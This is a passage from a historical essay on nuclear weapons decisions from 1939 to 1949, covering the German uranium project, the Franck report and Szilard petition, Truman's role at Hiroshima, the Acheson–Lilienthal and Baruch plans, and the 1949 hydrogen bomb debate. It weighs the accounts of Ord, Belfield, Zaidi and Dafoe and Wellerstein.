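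Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of what became the Manhattan Project and the project received top priority for supplies. Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants in Tennessee, accounted for 60% of the cost, the plutonium plant at Hanford for 20%, and Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, for 4%. Employment peaked at about 125,000.

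Ord says in one place that the programme used about 0.05% of American GDP at its peak, and in another that it used 0.4%. His own spending data support the larger figure. The programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or 0.75% of a year's GDP. It spent 51% of that in 1944, which is nearly 0.4% of GDP. The total was still only about nine days of American war spending.

### What Germany was doing

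Frisch and Peierls had also argued that Britain should begin production quickly, even if it never meant to attack first. They reasoned that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb on a large scale, so the best answer to a German one would be the threat to retaliate with another. Frisch later explained that the idea of the bomb was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

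In 1939 Germany had two rival uranium projects, one under the education ministry and one under the army, and the army took over within days of the outbreak of war. It seized the ministry's uranium oxide and then the leading physics institute in Berlin. By late September Heisenberg saw that fission might be used in a reactor, or in an explosive if someone could isolate uranium-235.

By 1941 the Germans were much less hopeful. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that Heisenberg then considered a bomb possible in principle, but thought that separating uranium and producing plutonium would each take many years. On 5 December 1941, with the German advance stuck outside Moscow, the army's research chief, Erich Schumann, wrote to the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to have a use "in the foreseeable future". On 16 December the army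 decided to cut its funding sharply and hand the project back to a civilian research council.

In June 1942 Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and received modest support for a small reactor. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* says the meeting only confirmed the earlier decision to give nuclear research a low profile, though popular accounts often treat it as the moment Germany gave up. The German army had withdrawn at the time of that earlier decision, ten weeks after Roosevelt committed himself and nine months before Groves took over.

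A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded by atomic scientists, credits the German physicists with quietly slowing their work to keep the bomb from Hitler. Its evidence is mostly what they and their colleagues said afterwards. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* holds that the project was never large enough to force that moral choice on them. The army's letter of December 1941 fits the second account better, because it explains the decision by the state of the war, without assuming sabotage.

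### Was the race an illusion?

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay addressed to people worried about AI, Haydn Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project scientists were "convinced by a mistake". Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious nuclear programme during the war, and the American bomb deterred nobody, because Hitler had no bomb to use. In Belfield's view, the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since no peacetime Congress would readily have spent 0.4% of GDP on an uncertain weapon. He thinks the chances of international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived only after Stalin's death in March 1953. He compares the case to the "missile gap", a later American fear of Soviet rockets that proved just as unfounded.

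The decade is a guess, and it assumes that Britain would have held back as well. But British scientists had judged a bomb practicable before the Americans did, and Britain tested one in 1952. That test relied a good deal on what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos, so it doesn't refute Belfield, but it makes a much shorter delay at least as plausible.

Ord considers the fear of a German bomb reasonable at the time and, to some extent, even in hindsight. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it had the industrial capacity. In April 1942 its physicists had a small reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Heisenberg later thought they could have used that result to argue for a much larger programme, but they did not. Ord thinks the most likely obstacle was a shortage of first-rate scientists,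 many of whom the Nazis had driven out. He also sees a danger in racing, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German effort and so probably raised the chance of the outcome the Americans feared.

The two disagree less than this suggests. Belfield grants that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", and when a reader accused him of hindsight bias, he answered that what they did from 1939 to 1942 was defensible. It was defensible on the evidence of those years, because Germans had discovered fission, their government had stopped uranium exports, and their army had taken over a physics institute. His better point is that after 1942, accurate information existed but made no difference.

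### Why so few people checked

Ord is surprised that the British and Americans spied so little on the German project, given how much effort they put into wrecking the heavy-water plant in Norway. The United States did send a mission, called Alsos, which first looked for evidence in Italy during the Allied invasion. It did most of its work only after the Normandy landings, when its members raced ahead of the troops to find out what the Germans had.

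According to the FAS, the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and their chief adviser on nuclear intelligence privately told Groves so. "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you," Groves replied. American officials reached the same conclusion by the summer of 1944. Late that year, in Strasbourg, Alsos captured the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist, which showed that the Germans had made no real progress. Groves held that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, the Americans had to assume that the best German scientists were at work with the full support of their industry.

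This made some sense. Groves would waste money by believing in a German bomb that did not exist, but he might lose the war by dismissing a real one. It is also hard to prove that a secret laboratory does not exist. But he set a standard of proof that almost no intelligence could have met before Germany surrendered. The FAS blames motive, arguing that the American military wanted the bomb for its own sake and the British had no interest in discouraging an ally from building a weapon that might win the war. On MacAskill's account, evidence is valuable only if it might change a decision. By 1943 Groves intended to build the bomb whatever Germany was doing, so he had little reason to seek better evidence.

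The scientists were thorough about other fears. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. Oppenheimer took this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton, and further calculations persuaded the group, including Teller, that it could not happen. They checked because finding that it could happen would have stopped the project. Ord regrets that nobody outside the project could review the result.

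The FAS suggests that the British might have stopped the whole project in 1943 if they had insisted that Germany was out of the race. Groves's reply makes that hard to believe. Still, when he gave it, more than half of the money had yet to be spent and Los Alamos was only a few months old. This was a missed window by the test used here, because the British had the knowledge but Groves, who had the power in Washington to act on it, did not want it.

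### Staying on after Germany

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project to deter Hitler. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. That autumn a British colleague told him that Germany had no programme to deter, and Rotblat left before Christmas. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner quoted by Belfield, says that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and that officials threatened him with deportation if he explained why.

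Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the usual story of Rotblat's resignation on principle is too simple. The story apparently became public only when Rotblat published his article in 1985, forty years after the events. Nobody disputes, however, that few others left. A reader of Belfield's essay noted that everyone at Los Alamos had access to what Rotblat knew. The *CERN Courier* finds it remarkable that so few people there questioned whether to continue, given that Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the resources to build a bomb.

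Some had found new reasons to stay. The FAS reports that by late 1944 Oppenheimer believed the public would understand what the bomb meant, and support sensible policies for it, only if it was used. Others had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war, a danger Bohr was already raising with Roosevelt and Churchill. Szilard shared that fear, and stayed in the project and tried to influence it from inside.

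### Scientists and the decision to use the bomb

Scientists had little say in policy by then because Roosevelt had arranged it that way. When Vannevar Bush, his chief science administrator, brought him the MAUD findings in 1941, he mentioned that scientists in Britain also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt preferred to leave policy to a small political committee, and Bush told the physicists to make the bomb and not discuss what to do with it. Ord calls this a large mistake because much of the best early thinking about atomic weapons came from scientists.

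Roosevelt died in April 1945. In May Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman. *The Interim Committee Report* lists Bush and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, among its members. The physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee as a scientific panel. After meeting on 31 May and 1 June, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

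On 2 June, Compton told the staff of the Chicago laboratory about the committee's work. The news set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Nine days later, seven of the staff, including Szilard and chaired by the chemist and physicist James Franck, finished their reply, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They argued that bombing Japan without a demonstration would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could stop it.

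Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. The Nuclear Museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. Compton had attached a note objecting that Franck's group ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and arguing that unless it was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of the group, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

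The Interim Committee did consult the four physicists on the panel, asking them to look for a way to persuade Japan without killing anyone. They reported on 16 June that they could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, records that the committee agreed on 21 June. The panel may well have been right that a demonstration would not end the war. Japan took nine days to surrender after the bombing of Hiroshima, even with a second bomb and a Soviet invasion in between, and some officers attempted a coup to prevent the surrender. But Franck's group was mainly worried about the arms race that would follow the war, and the panel's conclusion about surrender did not address that concern.

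Szilard had already taken a memorandum to Byrnes in the spring, but Byrnes refused to pass it to Truman. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July Szilard circulated a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. He and 69 others signed the final version of 17 July. Ord and Belfield both say that Byrnes stopped the petition, but they seem to have confused it with the spring memorandum. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces the petition from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who insisted on official channels and held it until August. Stimson was in Europe with Truman, his assistant filed the petition as secret, and neither man saw it.

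Secrecy also limited the number of signatures, since most of the workforce did not know they were making a bomb. Military officials stopped the petition at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure, although he was himself advising the government on the bomb's use at the time.

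### What Truman decided

All these appeals assumed that Truman had a decision to make. Wellerstein doubts this in his 2025 book, reviewed in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026). He argues that Truman inherited a project that went ahead without his direction or input. Nobody held a substantive debate on whether to use the bomb, and Groves described Truman's role as one of "noninterference". Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves gave him a 23-page memorandum, and Truman complained that he didn't like to read papers.

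Truman intervened once, when he agreed with Stimson that Kyoto, the old imperial capital, should be removed from the target list. Groves's planners had put it at the top. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors "and not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Hiroshima was a city with a military headquarters, but Kuznick writes in *The Decision to Risk the Future* that the planners aimed at its civilian part.

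Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, takes Truman's journal literally, which he acknowledges is "contrary to most scholars". He thinks Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima so much that Truman believed he was choosing a military base over a city. He also thinks Truman did not expect a second bomb so soon. On 24 July, Stimson showed Truman a telegram predicting that the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready around 6 August and the next around 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which was ready at nearly the same time as the first tested type and destroyed Hiroshima. If Truman missed the distinction, he would have expected only one attack in early August.

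The argument is stronger for resting on records from the time, but it depends on how Truman read them. Stimson's diary describes the discussion of Kyoto as strategic, because destroying the city might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against Russia. It does not show what Truman believed about Hiroshima. A man writing in his own journal may also be trying to make himself feel better. Truman had at least understood the larger danger. Kuznick cites his recollection that he shared Stimson's fear that the bomb might end up destroying the whole world. Truman could have understood this and still been mistaken about Hiroshima, and Wellerstein's reading has the advantage of explaining why his behaviour changed so abruptly.

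According to Wellerstein in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way. On 10 August Groves reported that another plutonium bomb would be ready within about a week. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the President's express authority. That afternoon, according to one cabinet member's diary, Truman said he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. He said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he didn't like killing "all those kids".

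Wellerstein regards this as Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb. It met all four hinge conditions because Truman knew what he was deciding, nobody could overrule him, another bomb was nearly ready, and the consequences lasted. From then on, only the president could order a nuclear attack.

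## Proposals for international control of atomic energy, 1944–1946

Truman's order of August 1945 settled who could use the American bomb, but not whether other countries would build their own. Niels Bohr had raised that question with Churchill and Roosevelt a year earlier. By the summer of 1946 American officials had produced half a dozen proposals for dealing with it. Most were forms of international control, which then meant placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under an international body. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal, and no government put any of these plans into effect.

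### Bohr's two meetings

Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, that the bomb project existed, and to start negotiating international control before anyone had a weapon. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned of an arms race and called for an open exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that he gave no practical details, such as how countries would check on each other or what would happen to existing plants.

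Churchill was hostile, and thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Accounts of Roosevelt's reaction conflict. Ord writes that Bohr convinced the president, who then sent him to persuade Churchill. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Finn Aaserud, write that Bohr mistakenly thought he had made an impact, and mainly left Roosevelt wondering whether Bohr was a security risk.

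The second account fits the other evidence better. Bohr had already seen Churchill when he met Roosevelt in August, and Roosevelt was known for avoiding disagreement face to face and raising his objections later with confidants. In September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill signed a memorandum that rejected Bohr's proposal and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt may have liked the idea in August and changed his mind, but he did not act on it.

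### Plans without a mechanism

At the end of that September, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant sent Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, a memorandum in which they agreed with much of what Bohr had said. They thought other countries could catch up with the United States within four years, and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They suggested sharing the science with all countries while keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections.

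In December 1944 Stimson advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union nothing without a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal government at home. By September 1945, when he was about to retire, he had concluded that Stalin would never make such a concession and that the danger was too great to wait for one. He proposed a covenant in which the Soviet Union would not develop a bomb, and in return the United States and Britain would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. He suggested no safeguards or penalties, and some of those who discussed his memorandum in the Cabinet thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement made it easier for him to propose the covenant, because he could leave a legacy at little personal risk.

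In early November, shortly before Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly committed to seeking international control, Bush wrote the first plan with stages. A UN agency would first spread basic scientific information. Inspections would follow, with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular".

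James Byrnes, the secretary of state, adopted a modified version of Bush's plan. He had expected the bomb to help him bargain with the Soviets, and he tried cooperation when it did not. A committee headed by two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, revised the plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took this version to the Moscow conference of foreign ministers in December 1945, where Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem. But Byrnes had left key passages on stages out of the American text, which angered Truman, and he had shut out powerful sceptics in Congress, who then worked against him.

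### The Atomic Development Authority

The United States needed a proposal for the new commission. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department. The committee handed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the only consultant who knew much about atomic weapons. He taught the others, three of them company executives, and did most of the drafting. In March 1946 they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

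The board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would not be enough. Most of the steps towards a bomb are the same as the steps towards atomic power. If countries merely promised not to make weapons, each could lawfully mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors, and inspectors would have to find out whether any of the material was being diverted to weapons. A single gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, and probably students.

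The consultants doubted that able people would want a job as dreary as inspection. They also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind, because inspectors can't look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Above all, they expected countries to suspect each other of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat too.

Barnard and colleagues proposed taking all the dangerous work away from national governments. They thought this was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. It would run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Any uranium mine it did not run would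 be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to know what the owners intended.

Countries and companies could still run small research reactors under licence. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Making that fuel would generate about as much power as using it, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

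The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, this would warn the others, which could then seize the plants on theirs. The consultants estimated that it would take two or three years to turn fuel diverted from one power reactor into a few weapons.

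Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse it with enough effort, but they still relied on it to separate safe from dangerous work. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), Groves gathered a group of Manhattan Project scientists within two weeks of publication to examine the question. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the idea was unsound and that people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run or closely supervise the power reactors too.

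### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In a speech on 14 June, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", then presented a revised version of the consultants' plan.

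OSTI counts only one major change, on enforcement. The consultants had said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on atomic matters, so that a violator could not block its own punishment.

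According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch made two further changes. He left mining and refining to private companies under the Authority's supervision, and he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The survey was not entirely new, because the consultants had already said that the Authority must first survey and control raw materials. But they had left the overall schedule to negotiation.

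The veto dominated the debate that followed. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war whether or not anyone cast a veto. This seems right about enforcement, but the Soviet Union had another reason to care. The United States and its allies dominated the Security Council, so without a veto a majority could have given UN approval to an attack on Soviet territory. By the time critics argued that the veto hardly mattered, Baruch had told the American public so often that removing it was essential that he had little room to back down.

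Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite order of steps. Countries would first agree not to make or use atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time. Two UN committees would then organise the exchange of information and oversee the agreement, and the veto would stay. By late July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko was telling the commission that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He argued that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

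### Who could walk away with a gain

The Americans wanted control before disarmament, and the Soviets wanted the reverse. Each feared that the other would take what the early stages offered and then leave. An agreement carried out in stages can last only if, at every stage, both sides expect to gain more by continuing than by leaving with what they already have. The table gives the rough sequence Barnard and colleagues had in mind, and its last column is an inference from that sequence.

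| Stage | The United States gives | The Soviet Union gives | Who gains by leaving next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Theory needed to understand the plan | Nothing secret | The Soviet Union, slightly |
| The Authority takes over raw materials | Its ore and most remaining scientific secrets | Its ore, and access for foreign geologists | The United States, which has learned where Soviet uranium is and keeps its bombs and plants |
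| The Authority takes over production | Ownership of its plants, and industrial know-how | The right to build plants of its own | Unclear: the Soviet Union may have a plant to seize, but the United States may still have bombs |
| The Authority takes over weapons | Its bombs and their design | Nothing further | Neither side clearly, but the American lead has gone |

Acheson's committee estimated that if a well-equipped country could build a bomb in five years, the theory revealed in the first-stage talks might shorten that by up to a year. The second stage would have required the Soviet Union to give up more. Wallace told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the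 United States could keep making bombs for most of the process.

The consultants had intended this advantage. They assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Under Baruch's version, the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other country could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

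Gromyko's sequence shifted the risk from the Soviet Union to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs within three months in return for a Soviet promise it could not yet check. The United States would still have had the engineers and knowledge to build more, but it would have lost time.

Smaller steps might have helped, since neither side would then have gained much by leaving after any one of them. Cohen and Pasvolsky's overlapping stages were a move in this direction, but they increased the risk that the Americans would reveal secrets before inspection worked. This mattered because a country can take back a plant on its own territory but not a secret it has revealed.

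### Enough access to verify, too much to be safe

Even a perfect schedule would have needed verification, a way for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on later work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe a trade-off between transparency and security. Suppose the Americans need a level of access of at least *v* to be confident that they would notice a secret bomb project, and the Soviets can allow at most *s* without becoming easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if *v* is no greater than *s*.

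In 1946 *v* was high. The Soviet Union was huge and closed, the Americans knew very little about its atomic work, and a few hidden bombs would have mattered a great deal. Meanwhile *s* was low, because American planners struggled to find targets for their bombs throughout the late 1940s. A plan of January 1946 listed 17 Soviet cities and asked for 196 bombs, counting reserves. The United States had only about seven at the end of that year. An inspector's map of Soviet mines and plants would have given the planners the targets they lacked. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so Stalin had reason to fear that such a map would be used for an attack.

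The Americans had secrets of their own to protect, including how few bombs they had and their attempt to buy up the world's uranium.

The Authority was partly a way to reduce *v*, because detecting an illegal mine requires less intrusive inspection than auditing a legal one. The consultants hoped the Authority could reduce its access as geologists ruled out more regions. But it would have kept the right to return anywhere, and its staff would have worked inside the Soviet Union. Stalin opposed admitting foreign missions of any kind.

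Soviet policy moved slightly on this point in the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned Molotov that their country looked weak because it seemed to oppose any control. In November Molotov proposed calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. This was a smaller concession than it sounded, because the bodies would still have been subject to the Soviet veto.

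### How long the monopoly would last

How much the United States would lose by sharing control depended on how long it could otherwise expect to keep its monopoly. In September 1944, Bush and Conant estimated four years, which meant until 1948. The physicist Herbert York wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists at the end of the war expected the Soviets to need four or five years. From November 1945, Groves usually said twenty years. The consultants, who needed everyone's support, wrote that the situation would change profoundly within "five to twenty years".

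The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Bush and Conant's estimate of how long this would take was about a year too short, and Groves's was about sixteen years too long.

Groves thought Soviet industry was primitive, comparing it in 1948 to an oxcart beside an automobile. He also expected a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviets. In December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of world output, and he believed the Soviets could not quickly exploit their own poor ores. But they found uranium in occupied Germany, which, according to their programme director, brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Cost was no reason for confidence either, since the Soviet economy produced about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project in 1946 alone, a point Zaidi and Dafoe credit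 to Carl Shulman.

Because the uranium purchases were secret, few people could question Groves's reasoning. Secrecy rules also silenced Bush, Conant and Szilard when they disagreed with him during the war. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. This was an unusual failure of knowledge, because Truman relied on a bad forecast even though the government had a good one.

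Ord reports that spies are usually thought to have shortened the American lead by one to two years. By 1944 the head of the Soviet programme was working through a batch of about 3,000 pages of intelligence, and another Soviet source put the eventual total at 10,000. The most valuable material included detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team. Without this help the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, and Groves's prediction would still have been wrong by about fourteen years. The scientists who predicted four or five years did not know about the spying, so their accuracy was partly luck.

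Espionage also hurt the negotiations. In February 1946, while the consultants were at work, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been active in Canada and the United States. Support for international control fell sharply, and the news strengthened those who wanted to guard the "atomic secret". Groves may have been the source of the story. Yet he had backed the publication of the government's official history of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. They also compared its first two editions and noticed that the second omitted a reference to a problem with the plutonium reactors.

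### The vote and the supposed missed chance

On 30 December 1946 (the 31st, according to the Carnegie Endowment), ten of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko had asked again that morning for a ban to come first, according to a news report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places the vote in the Security Council, but Holloway is clear that the commission took it. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, and the plan was effectively dead.

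Zaidi and Dafoe think this failure had more than enough causes. Stalin wanted a bomb, and neither staging nor verification had an obvious solution. The American and Soviet governments were quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran, and by mid-1946 Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better-organised policy would not have changed the result. The changes that might have done so are remote, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or Stalin's death in autumn 1945. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, they are too far from the historical record to show that anyone missed a chance.

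Historical evidence about Soviet motives supports this view. Holloway notes that in August 1945 Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb, and thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly while offering a reasonable-looking alternative. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whose history Zaidi and Dafoe cite, find that Stalin did not much fear the bomb or an arms race. They see the Gromyko Plan as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to learn more about the American programme. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

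Most of this evidence concerns the period after Hiroshima. The cables Holloway describes date mainly from the last three months of 1946, and Gromyko was recalling that year's negotiations. The approach Bohr wanted, in 1944 or early 1945, would have come before the crash programme, the spy scandal and the worst of the quarrels. The Soviet project had restarted in 1943 with about 20 scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union were exchanging military information as allies, and the United States even granted a Soviet request for uranium, though it deliberately sent an impure sample. Ord adds that the Americans had little to lose by telling the Soviets about the bomb, because spies had already told them.

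He also says it is unclear how much this would have helped. Stalin had known of the British and American work since early in the war, and by February 1945 he probably knew that his allies were gaining control of the world's uranium. An announcement would have shown some trust, but it would not have made him willing to admit inspectors, and Bohr had no plan for international control without them.

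Three of the hinge conditions held in 1944. The stakes were lasting, Bohr, Bush and Conant understood them, and Bohr got a hearing from both Roosevelt and Churchill. Openness is doubtful, because an agreement to prevent an arms race was probably out of reach even then, although the evidence is thinner than for 1946. Roosevelt could certainly have taken the smaller step of telling Stalin about the bomb in 1944, and Truman could have told Stalin plainly at Potsdam in July 1945 instead of avoiding the subject. Either disclosure would have revealed very little, and might have left the two governments somewhat less suspicious of each other when negotiations began.

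## The hydrogen bomb and the proposed test ban, 1949–1952

The American monopoly that had shaped the negotiations of 1946 ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. In September an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the test on the 23rd. Scientists had expected a Soviet bomb at about this time, but most officials had not. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that James Webb, the under secretary of state, told the Cabinet that "we are in a straight race with the Russians".

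Several physicists and officials wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Los Alamos had studied the idea since the war but put little effort into it. Teller, its most consistent supporter, recalled that three senior physicists had together spent about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. As late as 23 August 1949, he put the Super last on his list of subjects for a meeting on weapons.

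On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American atomic weapons, proposed an effort comparable to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. Five days later Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They pointed out that a leading Soviet physicist was an expert on the light elements involved, and that a country with fewer ordinary atomic bombs had good reason to try for a bigger one. They were inferring a rival's programme from what the rival could do and might want, as others had in 1939.

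### The committee's report

The AEC took the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. It asked whether the country would use a hydrogen bomb if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing weapons. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously advised against an all-out programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, although its members thought an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. They supported other atomic weapons, recommending more atomic bombs for battlefield use and urgent studies of how to expand the production of bomb material. They objected to the hydrogen bomb because its power was limited only by what a carrier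 could deliver. One bomb might devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it only against military targets. All eight members hoped that the world could avoid developing it, and none wanted the United States to take the lead. They also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement.

They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued in an annex that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide". They expected the weapon to damage America's standing abroad. They were not certain that the Soviet Union could build one within a decade, and they thought that an American programme would not deter it from trying. If the Soviets did build and use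 one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the United States might set an example and put some limit on "the totality of war".

In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which was harsher than anything the majority had written. They wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong to begin such a programme, and to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop or build these weapons. They thought the pledge could work even "without control machinery", because physical instruments would very probably detect another power's test. If somebody cheated, they considered American atomic bombs an adequate means of retaliation. They did not specify what the United States should do if Moscow refused,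 but the main report described them as making the American commitment not to develop the weapon conditional on the Soviet response.

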